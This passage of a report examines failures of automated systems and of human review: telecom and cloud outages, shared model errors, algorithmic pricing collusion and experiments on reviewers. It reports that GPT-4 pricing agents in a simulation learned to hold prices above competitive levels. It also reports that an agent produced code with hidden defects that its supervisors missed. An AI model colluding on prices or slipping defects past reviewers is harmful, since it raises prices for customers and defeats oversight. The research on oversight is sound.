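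The company also decided to give its mobile and fixed-line services separate core networks, so that one fault couldn't take down both. Rogers' *Responses to new RFIs* (2022) estimated the cost at C$261 million, excluding running costs, or about C$22 for each of the 12 million customers affected. The reviewers regarded the shared core as a common design choice rather than a flaw. The separation was unfinished when they wrote their report. In July 2024, the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) stated that Rogers had confirmed it had implemented all measures.

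### AT&T's skipped review

AT&T's outage of 22 February 2024 also began with a mistake during overnight maintenance. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), one employee set up a piece of network equipment incorrectly. AT&T's procedures required another employee to review such work, but no one did. A second employee then loaded the change onto the live network at 2:42 a.m.

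Other equipment spread the error, and an automatic safeguard called Protection Mode disconnected every device to keep the fault from reaching other systems. The outage, which began at 2:45, affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls and over 25,000 calls to emergency call centres.

Three minutes is too little time for a person to recognise an unfamiliar fault, find its source and reverse it. AT&T's staff still did much better than Rogers', removing the faulty equipment in close to two hours. But as service returned, millions of phones tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the systems that register them. Registrations didn't return to normal until 12:30 pm.

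AT&T had automated the shutdown without preparing adequately for the restart. Rogers had learned from an outage in April 2021 to reconnect customers gradually, which made its recovery in 2022 smoother. A firm that installs an automatic stop therefore needs to test how it will restart the system, particularly if customers depend on it in emergencies.

The missing review had different causes at the two operators. At Rogers, an algorithm gave the change a rating that didn't require extra scrutiny. AT&T did require a review, but its systems allowed staff to load the change without one. AT&T now requires confirmation of the review before maintenance work can start. Within 48 hours of the outage, it also scanned its network for equipment lacking the control that would have contained the error, and added the control.

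In a later notice to operators, the FCC listed recommended practices for managing network changes and noted that all of them had existed for almost a decade or more. So AT&T didn't need new technology to prevent the outage. The FCC's technical staff also found that AT&T's laboratory tests had missed the error, so a test might not have prevented the Rogers outage either.

### Amazon's outages and the old wiki

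Of these cases, only Amazon's incidents of early 2026 have a confirmed link to a language model, though the extent of AI's role is disputed. Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). In one of them, on 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details for about six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment".

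The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon document about the incidents. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and the second left this out. CNBC obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

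Amazon replied that the incidents were separate and unrelated, that none involved code written by AI, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon confirmed in its reply that AI contributed to one incident but didn't say which, so there is no good basis for blaming AI for the six-hour outage. The reply covers only that week's incidents and doesn't settle whether AI-assisted changes contributed to earlier ones. The deleted sentence may have been an embarrassing truth or an error in a draft, and nobody outside Amazon has published the evidence needed to tell which.

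Reports also conflict on whether Amazon added an approval step. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell's briefing note stated that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* includes a similar denial.

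CNBC reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site. Amazon could have done this without a special rule for AI, for example by slowing all changes to the checkout system, whether or not AI had helped write them. The company has confirmed only that it updated its internal guidance.

The engineer, not the AI tool, made the change, and so could have stopped the error in time. This was in effect prior review, and it failed because the engineer accepted a wrong recommendation. Extra approval by a senior colleague would have helped only if that colleague had recognised that the advice was out of date. Correcting the wiki would have been a more direct fix, just as resolving the two conflicting policies on its website would have been for Air Canada.

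Such failures can be hard to classify as AI or human errors. GeekWire reported that Amazon blamed a separate disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025 on a user's mistake in setting access controls, not on its AI tool. But an outage can depend on both an engineer's mistake and an AI tool's, so blaming the engineer doesn't rule out the tool as a cause.

### How long people had to act

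| Case | Type of system | Missing check | Speed | Time to detection | Loss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Rule-based order software | Second technician; automatic order limit | About 1,500 trades a second | Positions seen at the market's opening; trading stopped after 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Independent review of controls |
| Penny prices, 2014 | Rule-based repricing | Minimum price enforced separately | Thousands of prices within about an hour | About an hour | Feared losses of tens of thousands of pounds at some shops | Amazon cancelled most orders |
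| Textbook, 2011 | Two rule-based repricing programs | Maximum price | 27% a round, about one round a day | Probably weeks | No known sale | Seller's price reset |
| Rogers, 2022 | Risk-scoring algorithm; staff made the change | Senior approval; laboratory test; router limit | First failures within 2 minutes | Incident call after 47 minutes; cause found after about 14 hours | Over 12 million customers without service | Router limits; separate management network; new algorithm |
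| AT&T, 2024 | Automatic shutdown; staff made the change | Peer review; control on other equipment | 3 minutes | Fault removed in about 2 hours | Over 92 million blocked calls | No maintenance without confirmed review |
| Amazon, 2026 | AI tool advising an engineer | Check that the advice was current | Not published | Not published | Not published for the AI-related incident | Updated guidance; extra approval reported but denied |

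Human error set off at least four of these failures. Knight's technician missed a server, staff at Rogers and AT&T made faulty changes, and Amazon's engineer followed bad advice. These cases therefore don't show that people are more reliable than software. Software made the damage worse by turning one person's mistake into millions of unwanted trades or disconnected phones before a colleague could correct it.

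The formula for the loss from a common-cause failure counts only the hours until the firm detects the fault. A firm estimating its possible loss should count the time until it can stop the wrong decisions, which may be many hours longer. Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions almost at once, and Rogers' staff knew that their network was down, but neither knew how to stop the fault.

Reviewing every decision would not have been practical for Knight. At ten seconds each, manually approving its 4 million trades would have taken more than 11,000 hours. A second technician could have checked eight servers in far less time. If that check cost $200 and was certain to find the missed server, it would have been worth doing if the chance of a $460 million loss was greater than one in 2.3 million.

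## Evidence on failures that spread across many firms

When Rogers' network failed in 2022, debit payments stopped working in shops across Canada because the payment network Interac depended on Rogers. Even shops that weren't Rogers customers lost sales. A *systemic failure* affects many firms at once, so customers can't avoid it by going to a competitor.

Automated systems can fail together because firms depend on the same supplier, because they use similar models that make similar mistakes, or because their systems react to one another, as when the two booksellers' systems drove the price of a textbook to $23 million. The evidence is uneven. Cloud outages are easy to observe, but research on shared mistakes comes mostly from laboratory comparisons, and a market crash set off by AI agents is so far only a fear among supervisors.

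### Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 20 October 2025 a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted customers' services for about 14.5 hours. Reuters reported that day that users were having trouble with Lloyds Bank, Bank of Scotland, the telecoms operators Vodafone and BT, and Amazon's own shopping site. heise online's *AWS Outage* adds the messaging service Signal to the list. The British names came from Downdetector, which counts public complaints. Someone whose banking app won't open may blame her broadband provider, so the evidence that the outage hit Vodafone and BT is weak.

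AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database that many other services rely on. Programs find an online service by looking up its numerical address in a directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). DynamoDB's addresses change constantly as AWS adds and repairs machines, so AWS fully automates the updates. The summary describes conventional software and doesn't mention AI.

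One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that updates continue if one copy fails. On the night of the outage, two of the copies collided:

1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan.
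3. The delayed Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because it had checked only at the start.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan for being many versions out of date. That plan was now live, so the deletion removed every address for the database's main entry point in the region.

A bank would make a similar mistake if it checked a customer's balance in the morning and released her payment in the evening without checking it again.

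Engineers had to repair the empty record because the software couldn't. They identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Most of the disruption came afterwards. The system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to re-establish contact with a huge number of them, fell behind and stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Later, automatic health checks failed on equipment that was working and took it out of service. Engineers brought it back by turning off the automatic removal.

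The outage also hit Amazon Connect, which companies use to run their contact centres. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some human agents couldn't sign in. A retailer that ran both its chatbot and its telephone line on AWS in Virginia could have lost both, leaving it no way to escalate a case to a person.

Customers who kept copies of their databases in other AWS regions could still use those copies, and servers that were already running stayed healthy. AWS has since turned off the address automation worldwide until it can fix the fault, and is limiting how much capacity a failed health check can remove.

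Moving to a shared supplier can make every firm more reliable and still make systemic failures worse. Suppose several banks run their own computers, and each bank is down for 20 hours a year at random times. A customer with accounts at two of them would find both down at once for about three minutes a year. If all the banks move to a cloud that is down for ten hours a year, each halves its downtime, but the customer now loses access to both accounts at once for ten hours a year. No bank would see this increase in its own downtime figures.

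### When every lender rejects the same person

Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to the same three lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, all three reject 0.1% of the applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 10 people. If the lenders make identical mistakes, all three reject the same 1,000 people. A regulator who examined each lender separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases, and couldn't tell whether 10 people or 1,000 had been unable to get a loan.

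When many firms use the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured its effect by dividing the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the models' errors were independent. In the lending example, identical errors would give a ratio of 100. In tests on public data sets, training models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

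Commercial systems from different suppliers also fail on the same inputs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared products that classify text, images and speech, and found some inputs that every available product got wrong. When a product improved, it did so mostly on inputs that a competitor already got right, so customers whom every product had failed rarely benefited.

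Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so a bank can't assume that a second supplier's model will catch the first one's mistakes.

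This research is weakest where it assumes that separate models would make independent errors, because some applicants are hard for any lender to judge. Suppose 20% of good applicants have little credit history, and each lender wrongly rejects 46% of them but only 1% of the other good applicants. Each lender still wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants overall. Even if three lenders share no software and their errors are independent within each group, all three will reject about 195 of every 10,000 good applicants, compared with ten if errors were independent across all good applicants. Most of what looks like monoculture could therefore come from missing information. Giving lenders records of rent payments might help those 195 people, but making lenders buy different software wouldn't help them much.

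The calculation also treats the three lenders as the whole market. A fourth lender could profit by lending to good borrowers whom the others reject, unless it misjudges them because of the same gaps in their records.

None of these studies followed real borrowers from one lender to the next. Such a study would be difficult because if every lender rejects an applicant, researchers can't observe whether she would have repaid a loan. Lending models trained on earlier loans became less reliable during the pandemic. This suggests how many lenders could make mistakes at once if their models learned from the same history, but it doesn't show how often they reject the same good borrowers.

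### Higher prices without an agreement

Pricing software can harm customers even when it works well for the shop. Economists have asked whether competing programs can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to cooperate.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms that used algorithms to price similar products. Each product cost 1 to make. Competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a cartel would have charged about 1.92. Each algorithm started with no information about the market. It tried prices at random, then increasingly chose those that had earned the most over time. It had access to its rival's last price but couldn't send messages.

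The algorithms typically captured 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a cartel would have made. For example, if a firm would earn $100,000 under competition and $150,000 in a cartel, capturing 80% of the extra $50,000 would give it a profit of $140,000.

The algorithms might have charged high prices only because they had failed to learn how to compete. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. Its rival then cut its price too, which generally made the original cut unprofitable, and both gradually returned to high prices. The algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, as human cartels do to deter it.

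The simulated algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its prices daily would take about 1,370 years to complete 500,000 rounds, though one that changed them every minute would take less than a year. The learning method also matters. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when an algorithm also worked out what it would have earned at the prices it hadn't tried.

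*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, provides evidence from a real market. It studies German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change prices more often and respond faster to its rivals.

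In the 2020 version of the paper, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it and didn't change if only one did. A 28% rise on a margin of 8 cents a litre would add about €1.12 to the price of a 50-litre tank.

Better demand forecasting can't easily explain this pattern, because stations with no competitors should then have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which fits gradual learning. But the researchers couldn't see the software. Two neighbouring stations may have bought it from the same company, so the researchers couldn't fully distinguish programs that learned to avoid price wars from a shared product that made both stations behave alike. Local conditions may also have influenced which stations adopted the software. The researchers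 tried to correct for this by using decisions made at the brands' headquarters, which individual stations didn't control.

Pricing software can also raise prices without learning anything. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that some large online retailers of allergy medicines could change prices far more often than others. A shop that reprices weekly has little reason to undercut one that responds within the hour, because it will win few extra customers before its rival matches the cut. Both then charge more, although each is only following its own interest.

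In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave pricing agents built on GPT-4 a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, compared with hundreds of thousands for the earlier algorithms, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices fell when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more, but they stayed above the competitive level. The agents' written plans suggested that they were avoiding price wars.

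A shop manager could therefore raise prices across a market with a harmless-sounding instruction, and her competitors could do the same without contacting her. Competition law in the European Union and the United States mainly prohibits agreements between firms, so it may not cover this conduct. As of November 2026, the language-model result still comes only from a simulation. Real shops face changing costs and many more competitors, and their customers don't follow a fixed formula.

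### What financial supervisors have observed and what they fear

Financial supervisors worry about AI agents for similar reasons. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) examines their use in payments and trading. It finds that trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work, rather than to trade without people. If these systems begin to outperform older models in tests, firms may rely on them for trading decisions, and many could then sell the same assets at the same time.

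For payments, the concern is that AI agents are unpredictable, while payment systems must be predictable. A bank can tolerate an assistant that words the same email differently each time, but not uncertainty over who owns £5,000. Agents could also move money faster and in larger volumes, so banks would need enough cash on hand to cover failed or reversed payments.

The Bank of England is using simulations to study these risks before they appear. In April it told parliament that it was testing "herding", when many firms make the same trades, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is also working on Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In this project, language-model agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. By November the Bank of England's policy committee was warning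 that agents at different institutions could amplify price swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

*How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has observed some AI-based funds adjusting their holdings much faster than traditional funds. Adrian forecasts that future crashes may come less from coding errors, such as Knight's, than from many systems reacting to the same information.

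The Financial Stability Board says that suppliers may change the model behind a product without giving banks adequate notice. If 40 banks used that product, their decisions could all change at the same time without anyone at those banks having approved it.

| Concern | Who raises it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier fails and many firms lose service | Bank of England, Financial Stability Board, Adrian | Observed in October 2025, with conventional software |
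| Common models lead firms to the same decisions | Financial Stability Board | Shared errors observed in tests; a resulting financial crisis feared |
| AI systems all trade on the same signal | Bank of England, Adrian | Faster trading observed; herding under simulation; a crash feared |
| Agents interact in ways nobody foresaw | Financial Stability Board | Simulated for prices; feared in banking |
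| Rushed security fixes cause outages | Bank of England | Feared |

AI is finding weaknesses in software much faster than before, so firms have to install more fixes in less time. The Bank of England expects this to cause more errors even in its most favourable scenario. In a worse scenario, a shared supplier shuts down as a precaution and several banks lose its service at the same time.

The Bank of England describes the ways AI could threaten stability, other than through cyber attacks, as less immediate and in some cases more speculative. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have documented a banking crisis caused by AI, but this is only modest reassurance because few firms have yet let AI agents make important financial decisions alone. Cloud failures, however, keep happening. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that recent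 outages at Microsoft and Google led the Bank to warn firms again about relying on a single provider.

### Diversity and faster recovery

Human judgement can also fail at many firms at once. Loan officers who trained at the same banks may be prejudiced against the same applicants, and traders copied one another long before they had computers. Adrian accepts that well-governed AI could reduce human biases and make decisions more varied.

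If one lender uses a different model, far fewer good borrowers may be rejected by every lender. In the example of three lenders with identical errors, 10% of good borrowers get no loan. If one lender switches to a model whose errors are independent of the others', this share falls to 1%. It falls to 2% even if the new model wrongly rejects 20% of good borrowers, twice as many as its rivals' models. A less accurate model can therefore make the whole market better for borrowers. But the lender that adopts it bears the cost of the extra mistakes, so it has little reason to switch unless the model also finds customers its rivals have missed.

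Regulation can unintentionally reduce variety among firms. If a supervisor published a list of three approved AI suppliers, each bank might be safer but more like the others. For this reason, Adrian advises against policies that favour a small set of approved providers.

Automation can also prevent or shorten failures. The Financial Stability Board reports that financial firms use AI to detect attacks faster than human analysts can, and that AI can help them recover from ransomware, which locks a firm's data until the firm pays. AWS's address software maintains hundreds of thousands of records and routinely works around broken equipment, which no team could do by hand. Nobody counts the outages this software prevents, so a list of famous failures makes it look worse than it is.

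Such software is most useful against faults that its designers expected. During the October outage, AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned. A separate system then returned invalid account data, and the site locked out legitimate users. AWS had prepared only for that system to return no data.

Backups also need to differ from what they replace. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor so that one could fail safely, but all three had the same flaw, which caused a failure only when two ran at once. A bank has a similar problem if it backs up its chatbot with a second one built on the same language model. The second chatbot will help if the first one's server breaks, but probably not if the model has misinterpreted the customer's request.

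## Experiments on whether human review catches errors

Most safeguards for automated decisions assume that a human reviewer will correct the system's errors without overturning its correct decisions. These are separate abilities. An employee who approved every recommendation would never overturn a correct decision, but would never catch an error either. Experimenters can measure both by giving people cases with known answers, which a bank seldom has for its own decisions.

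### People and AI working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a bank employee does under prior review. Most of the AI systems were older than today's language models.

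On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues used standard deviations so that they could compare experiments with different scoring systems. If scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of ten points, these differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One of the pooled studies found both patterns using the same experimental design:

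| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference on average.

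These experiments suggest that the car lender whose software made more profitable loans than its underwriters might have lost some of that gain if it had given the underwriters the final say. But most of the experiments measured performance rather than money, and a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still save a bank money if she prevents the most expensive mistakes.

The comparison with the better of the two is also demanding, because a firm may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. Choosing the higher score after the experiment slightly favours whichever score was raised by luck.

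Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 results. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

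In the 2026 results, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result, but it fits the 2024 finding that people add most where they are better than the AI. A bank might therefore gain more from an employee who calls the customer about a missing fact than from one who repeats the software's whole calculation.

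### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is one reason a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI's performance alone would suggest, since the person adds cost but corrects few errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Banks can easily create the same imbalance by letting employees approve a recommendation with one click but requiring a written explanation to override it.

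Estimates of how often automation bias occurs vary widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which people assessed pathology images, measured a rate of about 7%. The AI improved their performance overall. Time pressure didn't significantly change how often the bias occurred, though the sample contained few cases. When it occurred, people under time pressure seemed to move closer to the AI's wrong answer.

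The choice of participants probably explains some of the variation in results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers had little reason to spend time on each case. Another three gave experts a realistic version of their own work and found a much weaker bias. The four studies that found no bias also gave experts a realistic version of their own work.

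Experts can miss errors in work that looks good. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a program that seemed to work but contained a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

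Better displays do not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. A firm that judged the screen by whether its reviewers liked it would probably overestimate how much it had improved the review.

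### Biased advice in lending and hiring

Reviewers are also supposed to stop a system from discriminating. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

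The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each one added up numbers for five minutes, as a substitute for a job, and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. They saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

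Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 received advice from a "fair" predictive model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and what it might do.

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. They favoured women when deciding without AI, stopped favouring them with the fair model, and discriminated against them with the generic model. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians. The fair model didn't remove bias by nationality, so neither a fairer model nor a human reviewer was enough to guarantee a fair result.

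Yet the participants often ignored the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a system's advice. But reviewers who ignore most of a system's recommendations can still absorb some of its bias.

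Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices. Their evidence for this is less clear, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices just as much when they had no AI. The model failed to reduce that influence, but there is no sign that it increased it. The experiment also simplified the job. A real loan officer can ask an applicant for more documents, and a task of adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a career.

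In another hiring experiment, University of Washington researchers simulated AI advice so they could control its bias. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Their choices reflected the bias in the advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### When errors are rare

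Even a fairly good reviewer can do harm if the system is usually right. For example, if 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer might catch 70 of the errors but wrongly flag 495 (5%) of the 9,900 correct decisions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All decisions | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 565 flags, or 12%, are right. At two minutes per decision, the review takes 333 hours.

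If the bank reverses every flagged decision, it ends up with 525 wrong decisions instead of 100. It corrects 70 errors and misses 30, but it also reverses 495 correct decisions. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer would have to flag fewer than 0.7% of the correct decisions (70 divided by 9,900).

The bank could instead have a second employee examine each flagged case for ten minutes, which adds 94 hours. If the second employee always reaches the right answer, the bank corrects 70 errors in about 427 hours, or roughly six hours of work per error. At $40 an hour, each correction costs $244, which is reasonable for a mortgage but not for a $20 refund.

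The same reviewer's flags would be right much more often if the system were worse. If 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, she would catch 700 and wrongly flag 450, so 61% of her flags would be right. As the system improves, a larger share of her flags are wrong, and her colleagues have more reason to ignore them.

People also tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which researchers call the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to make the same mistake. In the bank example, only 1% of decisions are wrong, so a catch rate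 of 70% may be optimistic.

Firms can reduce the work by reviewing only the cases that software flags as doubtful, but reviewers then never see the errors that the software missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this choice for US food-benefit payments. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if staff checked only flagged cases, compared with 24 if staff also carried out ordinary reviews.

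### What makes a review effective

According to an opinion article in FedScoop, a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring human involvement without having the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. The decision is then the same as it would have been without the review.

The value of extra time depends on how hard the errors are to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which

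chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where V is the time spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If two minutes are enough to catch 70% of errors, κ is about 1.7 minutes, and one minute would catch 45%. Cutting the review to one minute would save the bank 167 hours but let through 25 more errors. At $40 an hour, this pays only if an error costs less than about $270. The formula assumes that a reviewer who looks long enough will eventually find the error, which isn't true if the evidence is missing from the file.

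She therefore needs information that the system didn't supply. For the disputed $180 charge, she would need the address history showing that the customer had moved.

Easy access to evidence can help reviewers catch errors, as a test on debt lawsuits shows. When a borrower doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should first check that the creditor's documents support the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites the relevant evidence for each requirement. With it, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. The reviewers were checking a creditor's documents rather than an AI's decision, so the test doesn't show that they would have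 noticed the assistant's mistakes.

A reviewer also provides less independent information if she sees the system's answer first. A firm can ask her to record her own decision before showing her the recommendation, as the metals retailer did with its salespeople's prices. This takes longer, so it suits a sample of cases or the most expensive ones better than all 10,000.

Staff need more than an override button to have the authority to disagree with AI. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and didn't express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. If a bank tells staff to "use judgement" but questions every override, they are likely to override very few decisions.

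The same professionals complained that they received no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were correct. Without feedback, reviewers who are usually wrong when they disagree with the AI can't find that out. Zalando could tell its managers' good price overrides from the bad ones because it compared the results. Feedback is harder to give on loans, because repayment takes years and refused applications produce no result to check.

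Heavy workloads can remove the benefit of all these measures. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025). Supervisors can also be too busy to step in early. At Alibaba, takeovers had the worst ratings when they came after customers had become frustrated.

A firm that expects the system to be accurate is tempted to spend less time checking it. Lijo tested how such expectations affect an AI reviewer of business briefs, each with nine figures to check. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting system made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but the result matters to firms that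 replace them with a second AI.

Finally, reviewers need to remain good at the task. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI, but combining them reduced accuracy when the people were worse. If a bank's loan officers spend five years approving recommendations and stop assessing applications themselves, they could become worse than the AI. Their skills would then have faded as Bainbridge warned, and their overrides would start to make decisions worse.

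### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to prevent the harms of automated decisions.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies ask of them.
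3. The requirement nevertheless makes a flawed system look safe, so agencies adopt systems that they should have rejected.
4. When the system causes harm, its vendor and the agency can avoid responsibility because a person had the final say.

Green concludes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

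The second premise is the easiest to test, and it's too strong as a general claim. Automation bias is much weaker among experts doing realistic work, and people who are better than the AI improve its results. Green acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff often disregarded risk scores that a technical fault had made wrong. But the professionals the Joint Research Centre tested didn't prevent discrimination. The evidence on either side is thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments.

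Green's argument can still hold with a weaker second premise, that some reviewers catch errors and others don't. An agency can't learn which kind it has from a rule that only requires a reviewer, so the rule may still create false confidence. But the weaker premise doesn't justify the conclusion that every system with a human reviewer is unsafe.

The third premise is about how institutions behave, and none of these experiments tests it. Requiring review could also discourage firms from adopting a bad system. If each batch of 10,000 decisions needs 333 hours of checking, the software has to save more staff time than that to be worth buying. The requirement is most likely to encourage careless adoption when the review is cheap and nominal.

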